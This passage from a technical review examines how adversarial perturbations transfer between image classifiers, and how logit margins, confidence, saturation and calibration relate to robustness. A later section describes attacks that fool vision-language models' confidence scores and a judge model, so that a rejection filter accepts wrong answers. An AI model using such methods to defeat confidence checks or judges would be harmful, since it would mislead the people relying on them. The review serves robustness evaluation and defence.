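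The successful signs, meanwhile, have a cosine of only about 0.004 with the source model's steepest direction, even for the best of 1,000 attempts. Such a slight alignment seems unlikely to matter much on a different model.

So the filter probably did select fragile images, but it may not account for most of the errors. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, which used no filter, networks misclassified up to a third of the images with noise of a similar size. Testing the services on another batch, with a single random draw for each source image and no filter, would separate the effect of the filter from that of the noise. Running the fast gradient sign method on only the images that passed the filter would also help. If its error rate rose to match that of the random signs, the choice of images would explain the gap. The experiment on commercial services shows that strong noise causes many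 errors, but not how many of them the L2 norm explains.

### Which wrong labels images fall to

Transferred perturbations mostly push images into classes that the test model already ranked highly. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) examined 289,244 successful transfers of PGD and Carlini-Wagner perturbations from the experiment on 19,025 photographs. The test model had ranked the wrong label second or third for the source image in 59.6% of cases, and between second and fifth in 71.1%.

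The attacks had targeted randomly chosen classes on the source model, so the attacker's choice had little to do with which classes most images ended up in. This is expected under the margin account, because a poorly aimed perturbation modestly reduces the correct class's lead over many classes, and the closest rival is usually the first to overtake it.

The classes that score close to the correct class tend to be similar to it. The next table gives the share of wrong labels that stayed within the correct class's group, and the share expected if they were spread evenly over all 999 wrong classes.

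| Source image | Classes in the group | Wrong label in the same group | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and other canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Primates | 20 | 56.8% | 1.9% |
| Cats and other felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Crustaceans | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% |

Dog pictures were also misclassified more often, averaging about 21 successful transfers each, compared with 15 across all images. Bird pictures averaged only about 12, so having many neighbouring classes doesn't always make an image vulnerable. Ozbulak and colleagues question whether plausible mistakes between neighbouring classes should carry the same weight as a misread road sign.

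These figures describe perturbations just large enough to succeed, because the experimenters stopped each attack once it did. A larger perturbation may push an image past the nearest rival class and into one whose logit rises faster. The wrong label can therefore change again as the norm grows, and the share of images misclassified as close rivals may fall.

Test models often agree that an image no longer belongs to its original class but disagree on the new one. Liu and colleagues found at most 21% agreement, which is compatible with the finding about close rivals because two models that each picked at random from the same four rivals would agree only 25% of the time, and less often if their lists differed.

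The commercial services seldom gave the source model's wrong label either. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, that label appeared among a service's confident answers for about 10% of perturbed images on Google and Aliyun, 4% on AWS and 3% on Baidu. A service can return both the wrong label and the right one, so these images don't necessarily count as errors. On Aliyun, the wrong label appeared more often than the right one went missing. Using a source model pretrained on all of ImageNet made the services' wrong labels match the source model's more often but caused fewer errors overall.

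With few classes, models' predictions can differ in fewer ways. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Schwinn and colleagues found that most errors under direct attack fell into a few pairs, such as cat and dog or car and truck. Models probably confuse some pairs, such as plane and ship, more because of similar backgrounds than similar objects. The attack itself caused some of this concentration. When the researchers added random noise to the logits, as part of a new method intended to make the attack try a wider range of wrong classes, the attack succeeded more often on all 19 models they tested.

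### When the perturbation destroys the image

A large enough perturbation can erase everything the model could recognise in the source image. An L-infinity limit of 128/255 lets an attacker turn any photograph into the same uniform grey, because no pixel value is further than that from the middle of the range. No classifier could then give a cat and a teapot different labels, however confident it was about the originals. The fast gradient sign method adds noise instead, and Kurakin and colleagues found that at 128/255 people couldn't recognise the pictures either. They limited the rest of their experiments with printed photographs to 16/255, which people see as slight noise if they notice it at all.

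Researchers can cause such damage by accident. Lindqvist (2021), in *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples*, ran PGD on Inception v3 with a limit of 8, a normal value for pixels that run from 0 to 255. But this version of Inception v3 rescales pixels to run from −1 to 1, so a limit of 8 did not constrain the attack. The attack turned the pictures into noise, and all the successful perturbations transferred to VGG-19 and ResNet-50. With the limit correctly scaled, only 19% transferred to VGG-19 and 14% to ResNet-50. Another attack left mostly blank pictures and transferred in 97% to 100% of cases.

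Once the picture is blank or pure noise, the model's answer no longer depends on the source image. The few survivors are images whose correct class happens to be the one the model assigns to blank pictures or noise, so its confidence in the originals can't predict which ones survive.

A strong perturbation can also change every label while the picture remains easy to recognise, so success rates alone don't show whether the picture was damaged. The noise control helps here too, because damage is the likelier cause if noise changes nearly as many labels as the perturbation does. Anyone who opens a few of the image files will see the most extreme cases, like the blank pictures that Lindqvist found.

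## When the source model is confident in the wrong label

An attack can stop as soon as the source model's label changes, or continue until the model assigns high confidence to the wrong label. Images from the longer attack usually transfer more often. But reaching high confidence also tends to take a larger perturbation, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra transfer comes from the confidence and how much from the perturbation's size.

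### Room for the two models to disagree

The wrong-label margin is the source model's logit for the wrong label minus its largest other logit. When this margin is barely above zero, the perturbed image is just past the source model's decision boundary. The test model's boundary is in a slightly different place, so the image may still be on the correct side of it. With a larger margin, the test model is more likely to misclassify the image too, despite the difference in boundaries.

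The first-order account shows how much room. Suppose both models have the same margin m and slope g on the source image, and that the perturbation is perfectly aimed on the source model but has a cosine of c on the test model. To produce a wrong-label margin of k, the perturbation has to lower the source model's margin by m + k, so it lowers the test model's margin by c(m + k). The test model's label changes when k is larger than m/c − m. With m = 4 and g = 2:

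| Cosine on the test model | Wrong-label margin needed | Perturbation norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 20 |

In this calculation, a wide wrong-label margin helps only because it requires a larger perturbation. But an image deep inside the wrong class may also have picked up features that many models associate with that class, in which case the perturbation's direction would be more effective against the test model too.

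### Kappa and the handwritten digits

Carlini and Wagner built the wrong-label margin into their attack. It minimises the squared L2 norm of the perturbation plus a constant times this term:

max(largest other logit − wrong label's logit, −κ)

The term falls as the wrong label's lead grows, until the lead reaches κ (kappa). Beyond that point, the attack can improve its score only by shrinking the perturbation. The attack therefore searches for an image at the boundary when κ = 0, and for a small perturbation that gives the wrong label a lead of 20 when κ = 20.

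"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) reports a transfer test between two networks of the same design, each trained on half of the MNIST training data. The transfer rate rose linearly as κ, the margin by which the source model must prefer the wrong label, went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the target model was trained with defensive distillation, a defence that looked promising at the time, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. The paper recommends testing whether any new defence stops high-confidence examples made on an undefended model from transferring.

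The test raised κ without holding the norm fixed, so it can't separate the effects of κ and norm on transfer. In another of their measurements, the wrong label's logit changed almost linearly along the straight line from a source image to its perturbed version, with a correlation above 0.9. If the margin behaves in the same way, each extra unit of κ requires about the same amount of extra norm, and a linear rise in transfer with κ is also a linear rise with norm.

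The digit experiment is also an easy case, with ten classes and two networks of identical design. Su and colleagues found a much weaker effect among 18 ImageNet networks, where a larger κ increased the transfer of the Carlini-Wagner attack only slightly. The attack still transferred much less well than attacks that use repeated gradient steps.

The transfer rate may have hidden part of the effect, because it was calculated as a share of all images, including those on which the attack failed on the source model. Raising κ made these failures more common. If a higher κ halved the attack's success rate on the source model, transfer among the successful images would have to double to keep the overall rate the same.

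A fixed κ is also harder to reach on some networks than on others. At κ = 40, the attack almost never succeeded on one small MobileNet, although that network was among the easiest to fool with a small perturbation. Su and colleagues attribute this to differences in the range of logits across networks.

Confidence in the wrong label predicts transfer poorly when the images come from different attacks. In the same study, perturbations made with a single gradient step transferred better than those made with repeated steps, and transfer worsened as the number of steps grew. The extra steps fit the perturbation more closely to the source model and presumably raise that model's confidence in the wrong label, even though they reduce transfer.

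### Logit gaps and softmax gaps

Wrong-label margins, like confidence, depend on the scale of a model's logits, and defensive distillation makes that scale much larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. A margin of 20 on the distilled network is therefore comparable to a margin of about 0.24 on the ordinary one.

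For this reason, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* proposed using the gap between the two largest softmax probabilities instead of the logit gap. The study pooled perturbed images from all its attacks and source models and sorted them into five bands by each gap. Images with larger softmax gaps caused more errors on all four commercial services, while larger logit gaps clearly did so only on Baidu. In a regression, the softmax gap was significantly related to transfer (p = 0.002) and the logit gap was not (p = 0.303).

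These p-values don't show that the softmax gap is the better predictor, because the logit gap's effect could be zero or just as large as the softmax gap's. With both gaps coded from one to five, the estimated slope was 0.010 for the softmax gap (95% interval 0.004 to 0.014) and 0.005 for the logit gap (95% interval −0.005 to 0.015). The softmax regression did fit better overall, with an adjusted R² of 0.82 against 0.65. The experimenters also warn that their p-values are approximate and that most of their results are correlations.

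They call the softmax gap "scaling-insensitive", but that is true only when it is close to 1. With two classes, the gaps correspond as follows:

| Logit gap | Softmax gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.987 |
| 10 | 0.9999 |
| 20 | 0.999999996 |

Doubling the logits can raise the softmax gap from 0.46 to 0.76. But once the logit gap exceeds about 5, the softmax gap hardly changes, whether the logits grew from rescaling or from a stronger attack. Above a logit gap of about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the top probability to exactly 1.

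In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) took 2,500 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all labelled correctly, and raised the logit of a chosen wrong class for 500 steps. After each step they recorded the source model's largest logit, its softmax probability, and whether the image transferred. The probability reached its ceiling of 100% almost at once, while the logit and the transfer rate kept rising.

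In one example, ResNet-50 labelled three perturbed versions of an arctic fox image "radio", all with a confidence of 1. Their top logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. The network's largest logit for any unperturbed validation image was about 52.

Another attack pushed up two wrong classes together. The source model's confidence stayed near 0.6 throughout, because the two classes shared the probability, but transfer still rose. The gap between the two largest logits is also a poor measure here. If nearly all the remaining 0.4 belongs to the other wrong class, the gap is only ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, however far behind the correct class has fallen. For untargeted transfer, a better measure is the largest logit minus the correct label's logit.

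The experiment is weaker evidence about individual images than its graphs suggest. Ozbulak and colleagues set no limit on the perturbation norm, so the norm could grow along with the logits and the transfer rate. For each pair of models, they also discarded the 200 to 500 images that had not transferred by the end, which guarantees that the curves reach 100%. The graphs show that logits and transfer both increase as an attack continues, but not that, of two images at the same step, the one with the larger logit is more likely to transfer.

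### Do the two findings conflict?

The results from commercial services and the 2018 experiment mostly cover different ranges of confidence. The attacks on commercial services included several that stop near the boundary, such as the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0, and softmax gaps differ widely there. The 2018 experiment almost entirely covered the range above the point where softmax stops changing. Pooling source models with different logit scales, as the commercial-services results did, would also have obscured any relation between the logit gap and transfer.

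In the digit experiment, if transfer rose linearly with κ up to 20, about three quarters of the rise came after κ = 5, where the softmax gap was already about 0.987. The gap would therefore have separated images near the boundary from the rest, but it would have barely changed during most of the increase in transfer.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as the wrong label's probability approaches 1, so the loss gives an attack less and less guidance. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) compares three losses for targeted perturbations computed on ResNet-50 and tested on VGG-16. A loss that acts directly on the wrong label's logit kept widening the logit margin and transferred much better than cross-entropy. It also raised the logits of other wrong classes, so the wider margin may not explain all of the improvement.

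*Transfer Attacks Revisited* raised κ from 60 to 200 in the Carlini-Wagner attack, and for at least one source model the error rate on AWS didn't rise. The logit gap wrongly predicts an increase, while the softmax gap correctly predicts no change because it is already within 10⁻²⁵ of 1 at κ = 60. Transfer may have levelled off, as it did for the digits. The two groups of images also differed, because the attack had a fixed number of steps and reached the higher κ on fewer images.

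Dividing the wrong-label margin by the source model's average margin on unperturbed images would avoid both problems. This ratio has no ceiling and doesn't change when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. It would be a sensible first choice for comparing several source models.

### Separating the margin from the norm

Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, published norms and transfer rates side by side, which makes a rough separation possible. They trained ten copies of each network from different random starting points and transferred perturbations between the copies. They also trained every design with two standard optimisers, SGD and Adam, which are algorithms for adjusting a network's weights. These are their results for the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, where VGG11-BN is VGG11 with an added normalisation step:

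| Network | Optimiser | κ = 0: L2 norm | κ = 0: transfer | κ = 30: L2 norm | κ = 30: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SGD | 0.178 | 3.9% | 0.991 | 82.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Adam | 0.141 | 3.1% | 0.265 | 25.1% |
| VGG11 | SGD | 0.303 | 6.3% | 1.185 | 95.1% |
| VGG11 | Adam | 0.232 | 1.9% | 0.369 | 5.9% |
| VGG11-BN | SGD | 0.240 | 3.3% | 1.044 | 86.8% |
| VGG11-BN | Adam | 0.201 | 1.4% | 0.462 | 8.5% |

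Raising κ increased both the perturbation norm and the transfer rate in every row. But at κ = 30 the transfer rate ranged from 6% to 95%, so the logit gap alone is a poor predictor of transfer. On the networks trained with Adam, much smaller perturbations reached the same gap, and they transferred far less often.

With κ = 30, perturbations from the SGD-trained ResNets changed 88% of labels on the Adam-trained ones, while perturbations from the Adam-trained ResNets changed only 15% of labels on the SGD-trained ones. The difference came from the source model, not from Adam-trained networks being harder to fool, and a larger norm is the obvious explanation.

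The norm doesn't fully explain the differences in transfer, though. Including the results for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, gives six sets of networks for each optimiser, since they cover the same three designs. For the networks trained with SGD, ranking the six sets by norm at κ = 30 gives the same order as ranking them by transfer. For those trained with Adam, the two rankings differ, and the two sets of ResNets had the highest transfer rates despite having the smallest perturbations.

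DeepFool looks for a small perturbation that just crosses the decision boundary. On the Adam-trained CIFAR-10 ResNets, its perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.283, slightly more than the 0.265 of the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 30. But the Carlini-Wagner images, which had a wider wrong-label margin, transferred about seven times as often (25.1% versus 3.7%).

This is consistent with the first-order account. DeepFool's perturbations were twice as large as the Carlini-Wagner attack's, which crossed the same boundaries at a size of 0.141, so DeepFool's must have been less well aimed. The wrong-label margin reflects both a perturbation's size and its aim on the source model, and a perturbation that is badly aimed there is unlikely to do better on other models. However, this compares averages for two attacks, which may differ in other ways that affect transfer.

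Holding the norm fixed within one attack would be a cleaner test, but the result would also depend on how confident the source model was before the attack. At a fixed norm e, a perfectly aimed perturbation leaves a wrong-label margin of e·g − m. Images with a small initial margin m therefore end with a large wrong-label margin, but they would transfer more easily regardless of that final margin. The experimenter would have to compare images with similar margins before the attack.

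Fixing κ causes the opposite problem in studies of confidence in the source image, because the attack then perturbs confident images more. For example, two images might have margins of 2 and 8 on both models, with equal slopes and a cosine of 0.5. At κ = 0, the attack lowers the test model's margins by 1 and 4, half of each margin. Both images keep their labels, so confidence appears to make no difference. A perturbation of fixed norm that lowered both margins by 4 would change the first label but not the second.

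### A lower bound on targeted transfer

Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, give a guarantee that depends on a margin, though not on the source model's. They imagine an ideal classifier whose probabilities match what a picture really shows. Let γ be the probability it gives the attacker's chosen label minus the largest probability it gives any other label. Let D be an upper limit on how far the test models' probabilities differ from the ideal ones on average, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If γ is positive, then

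share of test models that give the chosen label ≥ 1 − 2D/γ²

or zero, if the right-hand side is negative. (The paper writes D as κ with a bar over it, which has nothing to do with the κ of the Carlini-Wagner attack.)

This follows from two standard inequalities. If a test model prefers another label, its probabilities must differ from the ideal ones by a total of at least γ. By Pinsker's inequality, its divergence is then at least γ²/2. If the average divergence is at most D, Markov's inequality implies that at most a share 2D/γ² of the models can have a divergence that large.

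With D = 0.1, the bound guarantees transfer to at least 75% of test models at a margin of 0.9, but only 20% at a margin of 0.5, and it guarantees nothing below a margin of about 0.45. If D is 0.5 or more, the bound guarantees nothing at any margin.

The assumptions are demanding, since all the models must share the same labels and D must hold for the perturbed images, where models tend to disagree. Assuming that the test models stay close to an ideal classifier that assigns the chosen label comes close to assuming that the attack transfers. Nobody can measure γ, because the ideal classifier doesn't exist. For an ordinary small perturbation, which leaves a cat looking like a cat, γ would be negative and the bound wouldn't apply, however confident the source model was in the label "teapot".

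Jiang and colleagues study a different kind of attack, which generates a new picture with a second object in the background. Without that object, their attack made the source model, ResNet-50, give the chosen label in 93% of cases, but other models ranked that label in their top five in only 2%. In one version of the attack, the top-five rate in other models rose to 7% when the background object came from a different class that looked somewhat like the chosen one, and to 34% when it came from the chosen class. This order agrees with their theory, but part of the increase probably came from the object itself, because ResNet-50 already ranked the chosen class in its top five for 150 of the 600 pictures with an object of that class in the background before the attack began.

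## When high confidence gives no protection

Multiplying a classifier's logits by a large enough constant raises its confidence above 99.9% on almost every image without making any image harder to perturb into another class. High confidence protects an image only if the image is also farther from the decision boundary, and rescaling, training or even a perturbation can raise confidence without increasing that distance.

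### Multiplying the logits

Take the photograph of a cat with logits of 4, 2 and 1, and suppose that the margin's steepest slope at that photograph is 2. Multiplying the logits by a constant multiplies the margin and the slope equally:

| Multiplier | Logits | Margin | Confidence | Slope | Margin divided by slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 1 | 62.9% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 2 | 84.4% | 2 | 1 |
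| 2 | 8, 4, 2 | 4 | 98.0% | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 20, 10, 5 | 10 | 99.995% | 10 | 1 |

The last column is only a first-order estimate of the input distance, but the exact distance doesn't change either. The largest logit for every picture is still the largest after the multiplication, so the decision boundaries don't move. Exactly the same transferred perturbations therefore change the label on the original and rescaled models.

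Two models with confidences of 63% and 99.995% may therefore be equally easy to fool, so confidence can't rank models by their resistance. Within one model, any rescaling of the logits preserves the ranking of images by margin, and usually the ranking by confidence too. For an exception, suppose a model gives one image probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and another 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225. The first image has the higher confidence, but the second has the larger margin. Doubling the logits changes the confidences to 70% and 75%, which reverses their order.

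Ordinary training can also inflate logits. Once a network labels all its training images correctly, it can still lower its cross-entropy loss by making its logits larger, even if its decision boundaries don't move.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) gives a theoretical condition for resistance by applying the √2 bound described earlier to the actual change in an image's logits, with no need for a Lipschitz constant. Rescaling the logits doesn't affect this condition because it multiplies the margin and that change by the same factor.

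*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) bases its guaranteed radius on the ratio of the margin to the local steepness, and trains networks to increase the margin and limit the steepness. To limit steepness, it penalises changes in the softmax probabilities when the image changes slightly. A network could keep that penalty low on most images by inflating its logits until the probabilities barely move, so a low penalty doesn't by itself show that input distances have grown.

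### Calibration is a different property

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right about 90% of the images it labels with 90% confidence. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

A model can be calibrated without being robust. If a network labels every picture in a collection correctly with 100% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated on that collection, even if changing each pixel value by 1/255 could alter every label. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" with 70% confidence is also perfectly calibrated if 70% of the pictures show cats, and no perturbation can change its labels. Temperature scaling, the standard way to improve calibration, divides all the logits by a constant chosen on held-out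 data. It can correct a badly overconfident model without changing any input's distance to the decision boundary.

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, argued that an overly confident model is more likely to be vulnerable. The best evidence on this question comes from *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022), which compared 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary networks of the same designs. It measured overconfidence as the average confidence in wrong labels. The adversarially trained networks were consistently less overconfident, even on unperturbed images. Under direct attack with PGD, the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

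This is a difference between two ways of training, and it doesn't show that lower confidence makes a network robust. Dividing an ordinary network's logits by a constant would correct its overconfidence without making it any more robust. Confidence also depends on other design choices. Two designs in the comparison had unusually low confidence both with and without adversarial training. One normalises the features and weights inside the network, and the other combines three pretrained networks.

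The results for calibration are less consistent. Grabinski and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were not always better calibrated, especially on unperturbed images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeated the comparison on a similar group of models and found an average calibration error of 0.27 for ordinary networks and 0.09 for adversarially trained ones. But across a broader, more varied collection of models, adversarial training made calibration worse. A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist perturbations.

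### When saturated outputs hide a weakness

Very high confidence can make a model look robust by causing the attack to fail. When the softmax saturates, so that one probability is almost exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is close to zero. Once the top logit leads all the others by roughly 100, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the other probabilities to zero and the gradient disappears. A gradient-based attack then has no direction to follow, so the image keeps its label and the experimenter counts it as having survived.

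Defensive distillation is the historical case. It used a softmax that divides the logits by a number called the temperature, and had four steps:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Use that network, at the same temperature, to assign probabilities to every training image in place of a single correct label.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, again at the high temperature.
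4. Put the second network into use at a temperature of 1.

This training produces the very large logits described earlier because the softmax divides them by 100. When the trained model is used, the softmax no longer divides them, so its output saturates.

In early tests on handwritten digits, raising the temperature from 1 to 5 cut one attack's success rate from 91% to 24%, and raising it to 100 cut the rate to 0.5%. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which works on the logits instead of the probabilities, later succeeded on every digit at a temperature of 100. When it targeted randomly chosen wrong labels, its perturbations had an average L2 norm of 2.2, compared with 1.76 on an ordinary network. Across temperatures from 1 to 100, the correlation between temperature and perturbation size was −0.05, so the defence had done almost nothing to increase the distance an input must move to be misclassified.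 The defence also failed to stop transfer, because a transferred perturbation doesn't need the test model's gradient.

The simplest way to detect this problem is to rescale the logits while computing the perturbation, then test the result on the unaltered model. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) did this for a CIFAR-10 network, dividing its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000. Without the division, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits made the attack a much more accurate measure of the network's robustness.

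Logits that are too small cause a similar failure, because all the probabilities stay close together and the loss hardly changes from step to step. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) multiplied a defended network's logits by 10 to restore a useful gradient.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, created the effect deliberately. They rescaled the logits of a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, which raised its average confidence from 97.1% to 99.98% and left its accuracy on unaltered reviews at 89.0%. The attack on this classifier in the table replaces words in the reviews. The table also includes an image classifier with very small logits, which Schwinn and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10.

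| Classifier | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy when the attack rescales the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, original logits | 17.8% | not needed |
| Film reviews, inflated logits | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Film reviews, training method that inflates confidence | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| CIFAR-10 images, logits close to zero | 52.3% | 18.3% |

Inflating the logits tripled a model's apparent robustness without changing any of its labels. The third row is more worrying, because nobody intended the effect. The researchers traced it to a step in the training method that normalises gradients. They recommend rescaling the logits in every evaluation of robustness, by a constant that gives sensible confidences on ordinary data. When they tried transferred attacks on the model in the third row, its accuracy fell, but less than it did after rescaling. A transfer test can therefore reveal part of a hidden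 weakness and still underestimate it.

Schwinn and colleagues examined 19 defended image classifiers and singled out four for unusual logits, confidence or gradients. A standard PGD test overstated the accuracy of each of these four by more than seven percentage points compared with stronger attacks. Its estimates for the other 15 were considerably more accurate.

Training at a high temperature may still bring some real benefit. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports "enormous robustness" from it against untargeted gradient-based attacks, which saturation disables. Raina and colleagues trained at a temperature of 200 and rescaled the logits before attacking, so saturation can't account for their result. Accuracy under the same word-replacement attack rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, a much smaller gain than the apparent ones in the table.

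In a transfer experiment, saturation distorts the results most when it affects the source model. The attack then produces weak perturbations or none at all, so few labels change on the test models and they look resistant. A success rate well below 100% on the source model is a warning sign, and rescaling that model's logits will show whether saturation is the cause. Saturation in the test model doesn't protect it from transferred perturbations, but it pushes nearly every confidence to 100%, so the experimenter must sort the images by logit margin instead.

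### When margins put images in the right order

Rescaling does not change the order of the logit margins within one model, but even before rescaling, that order may not match the order of the input distances. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* introduced the term margin consistency for models in which the two orders match, so that for any two images, the one with the smaller logit margin also has the smaller input distance.

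The paper proves that this property is necessary and sufficient for a margin threshold to work. For any chosen perturbation norm, an image counts as vulnerable if its input distance is no larger than that norm. In a margin-consistent model, the threshold is the margin of the vulnerable image with the longest input distance. Because margins and input distances are in the same order, the vulnerable images are exactly those with margins at or below the threshold.

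To show the converse, suppose image A has a margin of 2 and an input distance of 0.06, while image B has a margin of 5 and an input distance of 0.02. At a norm of 0.04, B is vulnerable and A isn't. A margin threshold must be at least 5 to count B as vulnerable, but then it also counts A. So if even one image has a larger margin but a smaller input distance than another, there is a norm at which every threshold fails.

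No real network is perfectly consistent, so the researchers measured how close each one came. They used an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation to estimate the input distance of each test image, then compared these distances with the margins by Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of image pairs that the two measures put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.75 means that they agree on 87.5% of pairs. All the models had training designed to make them robust:

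| Models | Norm | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 17 CIFAR-10 models | L-infinity | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| 2 other CIFAR-10 models | L-infinity | 0.28 and 0.43 |
| 13 CIFAR-100 models | L-infinity | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| 10 CIFAR-10 models | L2 | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| 5 ImageNet models | L-infinity | 0.63 to 0.78 |

For most of these models, the margin works well as a quick test for vulnerable images. On the 30 more consistent CIFAR models in the L-infinity rows, a threshold that catches 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255 also wrongly flags between 12% and 33% of the others. On the two exceptions, it wrongly flags about 83%, so it is nearly useless. For the consistent models, the margin can save a lot of computation, because the researchers could closely estimate a model's robust accuracy on the full test set of 10,000 images after attacking only 500 to set a threshold.

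The correlation doesn't depend on how robust a model is overall. The model with a correlation of 0.43 keeps 63.9% accuracy under a strong attack, one of the highest figures in the group. Both exceptions come from training methods that directly increase the distance between images and the decision boundary. This may explain the mismatch, since such training can move the boundary away from an image without widening its logit margin to match.

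The model with a correlation of 0.28 is also one of two networks in the study by Schwinn and colleagues with an average confidence of 0.948. Most of the other defended networks averaged 0.666. So one of the most confident networks in that study also has the weakest correlation between margin and input distance. The scale of its logits can't explain the weak correlation, because multiplying them by a positive constant wouldn't change a rank correlation.

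In the two exceptions, the features in the model's last layer contain better information about input distance than the margins do. The researchers trained a small extra network to estimate input distance from these features, using 5,000 images whose distances they had measured. Using its estimates instead of the margins raised the correlation with input distance from 0.28 to 0.57 in one model and from 0.43 to 0.62 in the other.

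All of this concerns direct attacks on models trained to be robust. The proof depends only on the two orders, so it would work equally well for transfer if the input distance were replaced by the norm at which a transferred perturbation changes the label. But the correlations in the table may not carry over, because resistance to transfer also depends on how well the two models' gradients align for each image, which doesn't affect the input distance. For ordinary classifiers, a direct attack at 8/255 changes practically every label, leaving almost no robust images for a threshold to pick out. Some images do keep their labels under a transferred perturbation, but correlations of 0.7 or 0.8 from adversarially trained networks are weak evidence of how well margins would identify those images.

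Follow-up work hasn't closed this gap. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) applies the idea to images of lung tissue and repeats the warning that input distances mean little in models without adversarial training. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) instead uses margins to detect perturbed images. If a network's logits change slowly, a small perturbation that changes the label can't move the image far past the boundary, so the perturbed image must have a small margin. This argument is weaker for networks whose logits change quickly. In the ResNet-56 described earlier, the margin fell so fast that a slightly larger perturbation could presumably give the wrong label a large margin.

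### Perturbations that change only the confidence

An attacker can also change the confidence without changing the label. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes an attack that searches for images the model labels correctly but with as little confidence as possible. High confidence is also easy to produce. Galloway and colleagues started from random noise and took 100 gradient steps towards each class in turn. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable, but the networks labelled them with 100% confidence, and adversarial training didn't prevent this. *CalCErt* (2026) offers a partial safeguard for medical images. It calculates how much a perturbation could worsen calibration within each confidence band, using a limit on how fast the model's confidence can change.

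The most thorough recent test is *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, which attacked four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters as they answered questions about pictures. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 but had to leave every character of the answer unchanged. It lowered the model's confidence in correct answers and raised it in wrong ones. The researchers measured confidence in seven ways, including the probability of the answer's words and small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. Before the attack, the median AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and question set. Afterwards it was never above 0.09, so wrong answers almost always had higher confidence than correct ones.

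That version of the attack requires knowing which answers are correct. Without this knowledge, an attacker can lower high confidences and raise low ones, assuming that the model is usually right when it is confident. The researchers tried this on two measures of confidence, and AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, which is still worse than guessing. They also simulated a system that rejects answers with low confidence. In the worst case, the attack made it accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected.

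The damage hardly transfers to other models, although only two of the four models were tested as sources. A test model's confidence is therefore usually reasonable for a picture perturbed on a different model, but it is of little use if the attacker could have had access to the test model itself.

The researchers also used a second model to judge whether each answer was correct. Its average AUROC was 0.655 on unperturbed pictures, 0.571 under transferred perturbations and 0.287 when the attacker could use its gradients. High confidence did give some protection against an attacker who could see only the second model's verdicts. This attacker reversed about half of them, and the verdicts that held were mostly those made with the highest confidence. For the pair of models with the strongest judge, the scores behind the verdicts that held were on average 0.335 away from the threshold between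 "correct" and "incorrect", compared with 0.047 for the verdicts that changed. However, this attacker used repeated queries, and the study doesn't report the same comparison for transferred perturbations.

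## Predicting which images will resist an unseen model

An evaluator who can't run the test model, perhaps because it is inside a supplier's product, has to use other models to estimate which of its predictions a transferred perturbation would change. The guide that needs the least computation is one source model's confidence, which takes a single pass. Averaging the confidence of several models takes a few passes. A learned detector also takes only a few passes per image, but training it requires attacking thousands of images. The most direct method is to compute the perturbation on a source model and try it on stand-ins, which are other available models used in place of the test model.

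### A detector trained on other models

*Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a model's label for each image. It calls an image attackable if the L-infinity norm of that perturbation is below 0.05 and robust if it is above 0.39, which leaves many images in neither group.

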